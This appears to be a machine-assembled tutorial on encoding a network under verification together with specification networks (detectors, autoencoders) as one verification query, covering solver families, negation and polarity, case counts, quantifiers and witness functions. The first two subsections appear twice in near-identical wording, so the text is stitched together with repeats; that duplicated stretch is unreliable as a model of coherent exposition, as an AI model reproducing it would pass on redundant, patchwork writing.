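# Encoding a neural network and its specification networks as one verification query

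## What the combined query asks, with a small example

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some set. Most properties people verify are statements about the network's own inputs and outputs. For example, ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is an aircraft controller with five inputs (the distance, angles and relative speeds between its own aircraft and an intruder). One of its properties is that it must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that this property translates into intervals on the five inputs plus a constraint on the output. An engineer can write the condition down because each input has a meaning.

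Suppose a network steers a car using camera images and must slow the car down as soon as a stop sign comes into view. The network's inputs are pixels, and no single pixel identifies a stop sign, so an engineer stating the condition by hand would have to describe, in brightness values, every position, shape, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use this example and add that anyone with such a description could run it as a detector and would not need machine learning. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, makes the same point about telling dogs from cats.

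Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by training a second network, g, to recognise stop signs and using its output in place of the condition. The requirement becomes "if g detects a stop sign, then f decelerates", where f is the network being checked, which they call the network under verification, and g is a *specification network*. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, can also serve as g. It reproduces familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a small reproduction error can stand for "this input resembles the training data".

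Strictly speaking, g *is* a description of stop signs over pixels, but training produced it and no engineer could read it. The proof therefore relies on g's version of a stop sign, including its mistakes. Where g misses a real sign, the requirement does not constrain f, and where g mistakes a red balloon for a sign, f has to brake for the balloon or the proof fails. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which uses generative networks in specifications to model real-world changes in images, accepts the same limitation, that the guarantee is only as good as the network in the specification. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. They also imagine regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV supplying reference networks.

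### Networks, regions and answers

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a vector of constants and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU network, that function is either ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) or the identity, which is common in the last layer. A ReLU is *active* when its input is positive and *inactive* otherwise. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, every remaining operation is linear, so the network computes one linear function for each activation pattern that can occur. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is the main reason verification is difficult.

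A query also needs an input region. This might be every picture with pixel values between 0 and 1, or only the pictures within some small distance of one photograph. Cordeiro and colleagues state the standard problem as showing that, for all x, if x satisfies a precondition P, then f(x) satisfies a postcondition Q. Verifiers look for a counterexample, an x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q. The answer *sat* means that a counterexample exists, and *unsat* means that none exists in the region. Newcomers tend to read these backwards because "satisfied" sounds like good news. The annual competition for such tools follows the same convention. Its specifications define counterexamples, so a tool proves a property by showing that its specification is unsatisfiable (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

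A third possible outcome is no answer. *E-Globe* (2026) makes the usual distinction between complete verifiers, which either certify or find a counterexample on every instance, and incomplete ones, which leave some instances undecided. Completeness assumes unlimited time, however, so in practice complete tools can time out too. In the 2026 competition, a correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. That ratio seems about right to me for a tool that people need to trust, but users should still expect many queries on large networks to go unanswered.

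## What the combined query asks, with a small example

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some set, including untested ones. Most properties people verify concern the network's own inputs and outputs. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is an aircraft controller with five inputs (the distance, angles and relative speeds between its aircraft and an intruder). One property is that it must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that this property translates into intervals on the five inputs plus a constraint on the output. An engineer can write this condition down because each input has a meaning.

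Suppose a network steers a car from camera pictures, and the car must slow down as soon as a stop sign comes into view. The inputs are pixels, and no single pixel indicates a stop sign, so an engineer stating this condition by hand would have to describe, in brightness values, every position, shape, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses this example and adds that anyone who had such a description could build a detector from it without machine learning. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) makes the same point about telling dogs from cats.

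Xie and colleagues get around the problem by training a second network, g, to recognise stop signs and using its output in place of the condition. The requirement becomes "if g detects a stop sign, then f decelerates", where f is the network being checked (they call it the *network under verification*) and g is a *specification network*. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, can also serve as g. It reproduces familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a small reproduction error can stand for the condition "this input resembles the training data".

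Technically, g is a description of stop signs in terms of pixels, but it was learned in training and no engineer could have written it. The proof therefore covers whatever g detects, including its mistakes. If g misses a real sign, the requirement doesn't constrain f. If g mistakes a red balloon for a sign, f has to brake for the balloon or the proof fails. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which uses generative networks in specifications to model real-world changes in images, also acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the network in the specification. To avoid systematic errors, Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators, or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV, might one day supply reference networks.

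### Networks, regions and answers

Each layer of a feed-forward network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies an activation function. In a ReLU network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) or, mostly in the last layer, the identity. A ReLU is *active* when its input is positive and *inactive* otherwise. For any fixed choice of which ReLUs are active, called an activation pattern, the network computes a linear function. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear, with one linear function for each activation pattern that can occur. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns, and most of the difficulty of verification comes from that number.

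A query also needs an input region, such as every picture with pixel values between 0 and 1, or only the pictures within some small distance of one photograph. Cordeiro and colleagues state the standard problem like this: for all x, if x satisfies a precondition P, then f(x) satisfies a postcondition Q. Verifiers look for a counterexample, an x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q. The answer *sat* means that a counterexample exists, so the property fails, and *unsat* means that none exists in the region, so the property holds. The annual competition for such tools uses the same convention. Its specifications define counterexamples, so a tool proves a property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

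Sometimes a verifier gives no answer. *E-Globe* (2026) makes the usual distinction between complete verifiers, which either certify the property or find a counterexample on every instance, and incomplete ones, which leave some instances undecided. Completeness assumes unlimited time, so in practice complete tools time out too. In the 2026 competition, a correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150 points.

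### Three families of verifier

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a logical formula has a solution over, for instance, the real numbers. For a network, the formula contains a linear equation for each weighted sum and, for each ReLU with input z and output y, the constraint that either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. Marabou, the verifier that Xie and colleagues extended for their prototype, works this way, and *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) describes its basic loop. A linear-programming solver looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. If there are none, the current branch has no solution (it is unsat). If the solver finds values that also satisfy every ReLU constraint, they give a counterexample. Otherwise, Marabou splits the query into subqueries, for example one with a particular ReLU active and one with it inactive, and repeats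 the process on each. The query is unsat exactly when every leaf of the resulting tree is unsat.

Mixed-integer programming turns the question into an optimisation problem. For each ReLU that could be either active or inactive, a variable restricted to 0 or 1 selects one of the two linear pieces. Everything else is a linear constraint, and the solver minimises the amount by which the required output exceeds the competing one. If the minimum is positive, the property holds. Integer variables slow the solver, so tools try to use few of them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes MIPVerify and two similar verifiers as first computing bounds that are quick to obtain, then refining them with the integer program.

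Bound propagation works forward from the input region through the layers, computing bounds on each neuron's value. Isac describes the common form, in which the bounds are linear functions of the neurons in earlier layers. These bounds are a *relaxation*, meaning they contain every true behaviour of the network and some impossible ones. A proof that uses them is therefore sound, but a failed proof may give a spurious counterexample that no real input produces. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that branch and bound deals with these false alarms by splitting the problem whenever one arises, because the bounds on each part are tighter than the bounds on the whole. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

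These families of tools overlap a good deal. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) classes both the modern SMT-based tools and the bound-propagation tools as forms of branch and bound, and α,β-CROWN switches to mixed-integer programming on some smaller networks. For someone preparing a query, the practical difference is that SMT-based tools work on a formula, mixed-integer programming tools on a set of linear constraints with 0/1 variables, and bound-propagation tools on a computation graph.

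### Two networks on one input

With a detector g that fires when its output is at least zero, the stop-sign requirement reads:

For all x in the region, if g(x) ≥ 0, then f(x) brakes.

The part after "if" is the *antecedent* and the part after "then" is the *consequent*. The *combined query* is whether the region contains an x at which g fires and f fails to brake. Both networks receive the same picture, and neither takes the other's output as input.

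Software verification faced a similar problem more than twenty years ago with non-interference, the security property that a program's public outputs do not depend on its secret inputs. A violation is a pair of runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs, so no single run can show one. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) addressed this with self-composition, which the journal version (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2011) describes as composing a program with a renamed copy of itself. One run of the combined program then represents two runs of the original, so standard techniques for checking single runs apply. Product programs extend the idea to pairs of different programs.

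Extending this to neural networks was a small step. *CertiFair* (2022) builds a "product" network that maps a pair of inputs to a pair of independent outputs, then uses ordinary verifiers to check whether similar individuals get similar treatment. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reduces a wider range of such comparisons to an input-output property of a single computation graph. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) writes the composition as a function from (x, x′) to (f(x), f(x′)).

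These constructions run one network on two inputs, whereas the stop-sign requirement runs two networks on one input, which is the case Xie and colleagues treat. They seem to have come to it separately, since they model their specification language on Hoare logic, the classical system of pre- and postconditions for programs, and the conference version of *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites none of the self-composition papers. They write one formula for f and one for each specification network, then join them all with "and". They observe that it makes no logical difference how many networks the formulas came from.

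A theorem in Bollig's lecture notes supports this. In his specification logic, one formula can refer to several networks. For example, it can require a small network to choose the same class as a large one on every input in a set, so that the small one can safely replace it. Bollig translates each ReLU network separately into linear arithmetic in polynomial time, and shows that deciding whether such a formula has a solution is NP-complete if it uses only "there exists" quantifiers. The search for a counterexample to the stop-sign requirement has this form. Adding g therefore leaves the problem in the same complexity class, although every ReLU in g can still double the number of patterns to search. The restriction to ReLU matters because when Bollig also allows sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, deciding formulas of the full logic becomes equivalent to Tarski's exponential function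 problem, and nobody knows whether that is decidable.

### The running example

The example input has two pixels, x = (x1, x2), and each can take any value in [0, 1].

- The detector is g(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.6. It fires when g(x) ≥ 0.
- The controller f has two outputs, brake = x1 + 0.5·x2 and go = ReLU(1 − 2·x2).
- The requirement is that for all x in the region, if g(x) ≥ 0, then brake > go.

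The *margin* is brake − go, so the consequent holds when the margin is positive. Each network has one ReLU, and both ReLUs are *unstable*, meaning that their inputs can be negative or positive within the region: x1 + x2 − 1 and 1 − 2·x2 both range from −1 to 1. (The brake output bypasses the ReLU. In a strictly layered network, ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2) would carry the pixels forward unchanged, since neither pixel is ever negative.)

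For f alone, brake is 0 and go is 1 at (0, 0), so the margin is −1 and the controller drives on. For x2 ≤ 0.5, the margin equals x1 + 2.5·x2 − 1, which is zero or negative on the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.4). This triangle covers a fifth of the square. A verifier given only f and the claim "brake > go" would correctly return sat.

Now add the antecedent. If the detector's ReLU is inactive, g(x) = −0.6 and the detector is silent. If it is active, g(x) = x1 + x2 − 1.6, so the detector fires exactly where x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must then be at least 0.6, which makes 1 − 2·x2 at most −0.2 and go equal to 0. The margin is therefore just brake, and

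x1 + 0.5·x2 = (x1 + x2) − 0.5·x2 ≥ 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1.

Equality holds only at (0.6, 1), so the smallest margin is 1.1. The requirement holds, so the correct answer to the combined query is unsat. The first two rows below are points where the detector does not fire, and the last three are the corners of the triangle where it does.

| x1 | x2 | g(x) | brake | go | margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
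| 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Neither network has this property by itself, because f violates "brake > go" at the origin and g has no brake output. Analysing each network separately and comparing the results is not enough either, even if both analyses are exact. Over the square, g(x) ranges from exactly −0.6 to 0.4 and the margin from exactly −1 to 1.5, but these ranges don't exclude the possibility that the detector fires while the margin is negative. Requiring both values to come from the same x does exclude it. Without that requirement, a solver could choose (1, 1) for the detector and (0, 0) for the controller and report a counterexample that no picture could produce.

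Including g in the query lets the verifier search for the inputs where g fires, and it can discard many of g's activation patterns at once. The alternative is to compute the firing region first and then check f on that region alone. This works in the example because the firing region is a single triangle, which x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6 describes completely. For a real detector, the firing region is a union of polytopes, potentially one for every activation pattern of g, and listing them all could take as long as the verification itself.

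## Turning implications, class choices and quantifiers into constraints

A verifier searches for counterexamples, so the constraints in a combined query have to describe a violation of the requirement. An engineer obtains them by negating the requirement and pushing the negation inwards until it reaches single comparisons. Write A for the antecedent and B for the consequent:

1. The requirement is "for all x in the region, A implies B".
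2. It holds exactly when no x in the region makes "A implies B" false. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) writes this step as ∀x.F = ¬∃x.¬F and notes that search-based verifiers rely on it.
3. An implication is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. The query is therefore "find an x in the region with A and not B".

For the two-pixel example, this gives three constraints on top of the equations of the two networks:

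- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- g(x) ≥ 0
- brake ≤ go

The margin is at least 1.1 wherever the detector fires, so no x satisfies all three, and the answer is unsat.

The query keeps the antecedent unchanged and negates only the consequent. Two common mistakes change the result from unsat, which is correct, to sat. One is to negate inside the implication and ask for an x with "if g(x) ≥ 0, then brake ≤ go". The origin satisfies this because the detector doesn't fire there. The other is to forget the negation and ask for g(x) ≥ 0 and brake > go, which (1, 1) satisfies. Inconsistent notation in the literature makes these mistakes easier to make. Cordeiro and colleagues use Q for the condition that the output should meet, while *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses Q for the negation of the desired property.

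### NESAL and polarity

Xie and colleagues write their properties in a language of their own, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language or NESAL. A NESAL property has three parts:

```
{ pre(u1, ..., uk) }
y1 ← h1(u1) ∧ ... ∧ yk ← hk(uk)
{ post(u1, ..., uk, y1, ..., yk) }
```

Each h is either f or a specification network, and the same network can appear more than once. The precondition constrains inputs only, while the postcondition can mention inputs and outputs. Neither contains quantifiers, and the two relate to each other as P and Q do in the standard problem. With u and v for whole pictures, the stop-sign requirement is:

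```
{ u = v }
y ← f(u) ∧ z ← g(v)
{ z = yes → y = decelerate }
```

The precondition contains the input link. The detector's condition belongs in the postcondition because it concerns an output. Xie and colleagues describe an implementation of NESAL, the Neuro-Symbolic Verifier, and have published its code, although Cordeiro and colleagues list NESAL as a language without an implementation.

To check a property, Xie and colleagues form the *verification condition* (pre ∧ networks) → post, where "networks" stands for the equations of all the networks involved. The solver receives its negation, pre ∧ networks ∧ ¬post. *Polarity* tracks how negation affects each part of a formula. A part is positive if it is under an even number of negations and negative if the number is odd, with the left side of an implication counting as one negation. In the negated condition, the precondition, the network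 equations and the antecedent are positive, and the consequent is negative.

The network equations must not be negated. If they were, a solver could satisfy the query by choosing an output that the network does not compute, such as brake = 5 at the origin. Xie and colleagues also point out that specialised solvers such as Marabou can process the ReLU constraints because these are never negated.

Theorem 1 in the extended version of their paper contains a slip. According to the theorem, f satisfies the property if and only if the negated condition is satisfiable, "i.e." the condition itself is valid. But a formula is valid when its negation is *unsatisfiable*, so "satisfiable" should be "unsatisfiable". A sentence shortly before the theorem contains a similar slip, in which a satisfying assignment of the condition, instead of its negation, shows a violation. The second half of the theorem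 and the paper's background section are correct. The shorter conference version by Xie and colleagues omits the theorem, refers readers to the extended version for the reduction, and gives the correct direction in its background section. The mistake is clearly typographical, but anyone who implemented the theorem literally would reject the example controller and accept one that ignores stop signs.

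Polarity also determines which approximations are safe. A looser antecedent or a stricter consequent can only add solutions to the query, so if the enlarged query is unsat, the original is too. In the example, lowering the detector's threshold from 0 to −0.1 enlarges the firing region to x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 and reduces the smallest margin from 1.1 to 1. The query remains unsat, and the proof also covers the more sensitive detector. A sat answer to an enlarged query is less informative, because the counterexample may satisfy only the enlarged query.

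### Detector scores and confidence

The simplest detector has one output and fires when that output reaches a threshold, so its firing condition is one linear inequality. If the network ends in a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the engineer can remove it and adjust the threshold, because σ is increasing. For example, σ(z) ≥ 0.9 holds exactly when z ≥ ln 9, or about 2.197. In an antecedent, the safe way to round this number is down, say to 2.19.

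A detector with a "yes" output and a "no" output fires when yes ≥ no. Xie and colleagues write y = 1 for "the detector recognises class c", but their class detectors have two output neurons, so y = 1 is presumably shorthand for such a comparison.

Classifiers with several classes often end in softmax, which turns the raw scores z1, …, zn (the *logits*) into probabilities pi = e^(zi) / Σj e^(zj). Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a condition about which class ranks highest can use the logits directly. A threshold on the probability itself, pc ≥ τ, is harder. With two classes it amounts to one linear inequality, zc − zother ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ)). With more classes, it becomes a bound on a sum of exponentials:

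Σ e^(zj − zc) ≤ (1 − τ)/τ, summing over all j other than c.

Linear conditions can approximate this bound from both sides. If the bound holds, each term on the left is at most (1 − τ)/τ, so zc leads every other logit by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)). Conversely, a lead of at least ln((n − 1)τ/(1 − τ)) over every other logit guarantees the bound. For ten classes and τ = 0.9, the two leads are about 2.20 and 4.39. An antecedent should use 2.20, which admits every input that satisfies the bound, and a consequent should use 4.39, which admits only inputs that satisfy it. The verifier can then report counterexamples that do not violate the original property, but any proof it finds still holds for that property.

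*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* approximates softmax more closely. Its property requires two nearby inputs x and x′ to receive the same class if the highest softmax probability at x exceeds κ. The leading verifiers did not support softmax at the time, so the method adds a linearised over-approximation of it to Marabou. A binary search over κ then finds the lowest confidence at which the network passes.

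Xie and colleagues define confidence without softmax. If |y| in their formula means the number of outputs, the confidence for class c is yc − (sum of the other outputs)/|y|. This is linear, so it fits into any query, but it isn't a probability (their thresholds run from 1 to 20). Adding 10 to all ten outputs of a classifier raises this confidence by 1 but leaves every softmax probability the same. A threshold that suits one network may therefore be of little use for another.

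### "The class is c" and its negation

A classifier chooses the arg max of its outputs, which is the index of the largest one. Leaving ties aside, "the arg max is c" means that yc > yj for every other class j. For ten classes, this is nine inequalities that must all hold. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of an "and" is an "or" of negations, so "the arg max is not c" means that yj ≥ yc for *at least one* of the nine other classes j.

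A class condition therefore adds inequalities to a single case when it appears in the antecedent, but splits the query into one case per competing class when it appears in the consequent. The controller in Xie and colleagues' stop-sign example chooses between "left", "right", "accelerate" and "decelerate", so a violation can take three forms, one for each command that can score at least as high as "decelerate".

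Their second test property shows why the position of a class condition deserves attention. In words, it requires f to classify familiar inputs correctly and with high confidence. The formula is:

(reproduction error ≤ ε and arg max = c) → confidence > δ

The class condition is in the antecedent, so the formula requires f to be confident whenever it chooses c, whether or not c is the right class. A violation has only one case to check, so the query takes less computation. Requiring f to choose the correct class would mean moving "arg max = c" into the consequent and adding a class detector to the antecedent, because an autoencoder doesn't identify a picture's class.

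Some requirements allow several classes, such as "if g fires, f outputs class 1, 2 or 3". With ten classes, expanding the negation mechanically gives nine alternatives for each allowed class, and combining them gives 9³ = 729 cases. A simpler version of the negation is that some class outside the list scores at least as high as all three inside it, which gives seven cases of three inequalities each. The two versions differ only on ties.

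### Several detectors and the number of cases

A formula is in *disjunctive normal form* when it is a list of alternative cases, each a conjunction of comparisons. Many verifiers solve the cases one at a time, so the number of cases matters. Joining two formulas with "or" adds their case counts, and joining them with "and" multiplies the counts. A violation of "A implies B" is "A and not B", so its case count is the number of cases in A times the number in not-B.

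The table applies this to a 10-class f and two detectors, g1 and g2, each with a score threshold.

| Requirement | Cases in A | Cases in not-B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| If both detectors fire, f outputs c | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| If at least one fires, f outputs c | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| If exactly one fires, f outputs c | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| If at least one fires, f outputs class 1, 2 or 3 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| If both fire, f does not output c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

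The requirement in the second row, "if g1 or g2 fires, f outputs c", is equivalent to two requirements, "if g1 fires, f outputs c" and "if g2 fires, f outputs c". Each gives nine cases that contain only f and one detector, so no query has to include all three networks. A requirement with "and" in the antecedent does not split this way, and each of its nine cases needs both detectors.

Vehicle, a specification language with a compiler for neural network properties, automates this work. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes how the compiler pushes each "not" down to the comparisons, turning not (x ≥ 7 and y < 3) into x < 7 or y ≥ 3. The compiler then represents a formula as a list of cases, joining two lists for an "or" and pairing every item of one list with every item of the other for an "and". The ten ACAS Xu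 properties become 42 queries in about half a second. For some formulas, though, the list grows exponentially. Twenty two-way alternatives joined by "and" give 2²⁰ cases, or more than a million. Daggitt and colleagues reasonably leave this growth out of their analysis of compile time, because solving so many queries would take far longer than writing them.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query language in which "and" and "or" can nest freely, so a query can state alternatives without listing every combination. The language has no "not" or "implies", so someone still has to do the negation before writing the query. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* mentions another way to avoid listing every case, which is to append a few neurons that compute the Boolean structure and leave a single output to check.

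### Reproduction error and other distances

When g is an autoencoder, the antecedent is a bound on the distance between the input picture and g's reproduction of it. Xie and colleagues use the L∞ distance, which is the largest difference at any single pixel. For the two-pixel input and an autoencoder with outputs g1(x) and g2(x), an error of at most 0.1 means |g1(x) − x1| ≤ 0.1 and |g2(x) − x2| ≤ 0.1. Each absolute value unfolds into two linear inequalities:

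- g1(x) − x1 ≤ 0.1 and x1 − g1(x) ≤ 0.1
- g2(x) − x2 ≤ 0.1 and x2 − g2(x) ≤ 0.1

All four inequalities must hold, so the antecedent remains a single case. For the 14 × 14 pictures in Xie and colleagues' test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the same condition takes 392 inequalities but is still a single case.

In a consequent, the same distance splits into cases, as a class choice does. Xie and colleagues' third test property requires two networks to agree on every output to within ε. The property fails if any output differs by more than ε in either direction, giving 20 cases for the ten MNIST classes and 86 for the 43 classes of their traffic-sign networks.

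The L∞ distance is convenient for the solver, but it measures error differently from the mean squared error, a common training loss for autoencoders. Under L∞, one badly reproduced pixel is enough to make a picture count as unfamiliar. The mean squared error is quadratic, so a linear query cannot express it directly. If the intended condition is a mean squared error of at most m over n pixels, no single pixel can be off by more than √(n·m), so an L∞ bound of that size is a safe, looser antecedent. With 196 pixels and m = 0.0001, the bound is 0.14, which is still informative. With m = 0.01 it is 1.4, and almost any output would pass because pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

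### Strict inequalities and ties

Negation turns > into ≤ and ≥ into <. The example requires brake > go, so its violation is brake ≤ go, which includes the boundary where the two are equal. The solvers can handle this constraint directly, since linear programming works with ≤, ≥ and = but has no direct way to express <.

Requirements that use ≥ are harder to encode because their violations are strict inequalities. The requirement "if g(x) ≥ 0, then brake ≥ 1.1" is true, with equality only at (0.6, 1), and violating it requires brake < 1.1. If a tool replaces this with brake ≤ 1.1, the solver will return (0.6, 1), which is not a violation. If the tool uses brake ≤ 1.099 instead, the answer is unsat, but that proves only brake > 1.099. Widening the comparison to ≤ is the sound choice, and the engineer can check any counterexample on the boundary by evaluating the networks.

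Ties between classes raise the same issue. At (1, 0), brake and go both equal 1, so whether the controller brakes depends on how the code breaks ties. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives ties to the class with the smallest index, so that every input has exactly one class. Under that rule, "the arg max is c" means yc > yj for every class j listed before c and yc ≥ yj for every class j listed after it. The controller therefore brakes at (1, 0) if brake is listed before go, and drives on otherwise.

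To keep the proof from depending on the order of the outputs, an engineer can require a strict win in the consequent and accept a tie in the antecedent. Both choices allow more inputs to satisfy the query, so an unsat answer holds under every tie-breaking rule. The margin definition in the running example already does this by counting a margin of zero as a failure.

Ties can also be common. In Wurm's definition of a ReLU network, the output neurons apply ReLU too, so several outputs can equal zero across a region of inputs. If the tie is for the winning output, the tie-breaking rule decides the class for every input in that region.

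### Quantifiers over slots and classes

The search for a counterexample already handles the outer "for all x". It also handles a second "for all", as in a robustness property about pairs x and x′, because the solver can look for both inputs at once.

Quantifiers over a finite list are abbreviations for "and" and "or". Object detectors, for example, often return a fixed number of slots, each with a score and a bounding box. With 100 slots, "if some slot reports a stop sign, f outputs c" has 100 alternatives in its antecedent. If f has 10 classes, each alternative combines with the 9 classes other than c, giving 900 cases. In a consequent, "some" adds no cases. The requirement "if g fires, some slot of f marks a pedestrian" fails when *every* slot's score is below the threshold, which is a single conjunction. In Vehicle, users can write quantifiers over such indices directly, and the compiler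 expands them.

Conditions about the same slot have to stay under the same quantifier. For a detector with three slots, "some slot has a score of at least 0.5 and a box at least 40 pixels tall" gives three cases. "Some slot has a score of at least 0.5, and some slot has a box at least 40 pixels tall" gives nine, six of which combine the score of one slot with the box height of another. The second version is looser, so a proof that uses it as the antecedent also holds for the first, but the solver might report a distant stop sign next to a tall lamp post as a counterexample.

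### "For all x there exists y"

Other requirements concern the existence of a suitable response. Suppose an obstacle stands at position x across a road, with x between −1 and 1, and the car can choose any position y between −1 and 1. A small network computes the gap between them:

gap(x, y) = ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(x − y) = |y − x|

For every x, there must exist a y with gap(x, y) ≥ 1. This requirement holds because the car can take y = 1 when x ≤ 0 and y = −1 when x ≥ 0.

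Its negation is "find an x such that for *every* y in the range, gap(x, y) < 1". The inner quantifier ranges over infinitely many real numbers, so no finite "and" can replace it. Dropping the quantifier doesn't work either, because a solver asked for some x and y with gap(x, y) < 1 will return something like x = y = 0, which shows only that the car can hit the obstacle for some choice of y.

Complexity theory suggests that no rewriting will remove this difficulty in general. For an ordinary requirement, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the networks on it. Here, checking a proposed x means proving that every y fails, which is itself a verification problem. Wurm shows that, for networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, the pattern of quantifiers in a property determines its level in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with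 NP and co-NP. Properties of the form "for all x" are in co-NP, at the first level, and those of the form "for all x there exists y" are at the second. Wurm also places at the second level the search for a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a network misbehave on all inputs. If the trigger's values come from a finite set, the problem is complete for that level, so a polynomial number of robustness queries cannot settle it unless the hierarchy collapses.

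Network repair has a similar pattern, since the problem is whether new weights exist that make the network correct on all inputs. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* observes that this is harder than verifying fixed weights. According to Wurm's analysis, it is also harder because unknown weights multiply unknown activations, which makes the constraints nonlinear.

Vehicle's compiler stops with an error if a specification nests quantifiers of different kinds. It turns an outer "for all" into a search for a violation, and that search can include further "exists" quantifiers but not a "for all". Daggitt and colleagues explain that neither the solvers nor the syntax of VNN-LIB supports anything beyond satisfiability queries. A specification can still join a complete "for all" statement and a complete "exists" statement with "and", because the compiler makes separate queries for them. *Vehicle*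 (2024) notes that some example specifications exceed 300 lines, which makes mixed quantifiers hard to find by eye, so the type-checker explains where the mixture arose.

**Searching and refining.** The engineer can keep a finite list of candidates for y and ask the solver for an x where none of them works. This is an ordinary query with one copy of the gap network per candidate. If the answer is unsat, every x has a candidate that works, which proves the requirement. If the solver returns an x, the engineer fixes that x and runs a second query for any y that works. If there is none, x is a counterexample. Otherwise, the engineer adds the new y to the list and repeats the process.

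In the road example, suppose the loop starts with the single candidate y = 1, which works for every x ≤ 0. The solver might then return x = 0.5, for which any y between −1 and −0.5 is far enough away. If the second query returns y = −1, the two candidates cover every x and the loop ends. If it returns y = −0.5, the new candidate covers only x ≥ 0.5. The solver could then return x = 0.25 and y = −0.75, then x = 0.125 and y = −0.875, and the loop would never end. Requiring the second query to return the y with the largest gap, instead of any y that passes, makes the loop end in this example, but does not guarantee that it ends for real-valued problems in general.

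**Using a witness function.** The engineer can also supply a function s, called a Skolem function, that proposes a y for each x, and then prove that the proposal always works. If s is a ReLU network, the query includes it as another network whose output feeds into the gap network. The requirement becomes "for all x, s(x) is between −1 and 1 and gap(x, s(x)) ≥ 1", which has only one kind of quantifier. An x violates it if s(x) < −1, s(x) > 1 or gap(x, s(x)) < 1.

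An unsat answer proves the original requirement, because s(x) is the required y for each x. A mistake in s can make the proof fail, but unlike a mistake in a specification network, it can't change what a successful proof means.

The query can be sat even when the requirement is true. For example, s(x) = −x steers to the opposite side of the road, but at x = 0.25 the gap is only 0.5, so the query is sat. Better training can fix some failures of this kind, and work on Boolean synthesis takes this approach. *What's hard about Boolean Functional Synthesis* (2018) checks whether candidate witness functions are correct by testing whether an error formula is unsatisfiable. *BNSynth* (2022) trains candidates, checks them with a solver and repeats the process until they pass. With Boolean variables, a true statement always has a correct witness function, because a finite table can list the right y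 for every x.

Over the real numbers, a correct ReLU witness may not exist. In the road example, any correct witness must give at least x + 1 when x is negative and at most x − 1 when x is positive, so it must jump from at least 1 to at most −1 as x passes through zero. ReLU networks compute continuous functions, so none can make that jump, whatever its size or training. Splitting the region at x = 0 solves the problem. The constant s(x) = 1 works for all x ≤ 0 and the constant s(x) = −1 works for all x ≥ 0, so two queries, one for each half, prove the property.

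## Joining the networks: one merged model file or several declared networks

A verifier needs the networks as well as the constraints. Tools usually exchange trained networks as ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) files. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes such a file as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is an operator, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and the edges carry tensors (multidimensional arrays of numbers).

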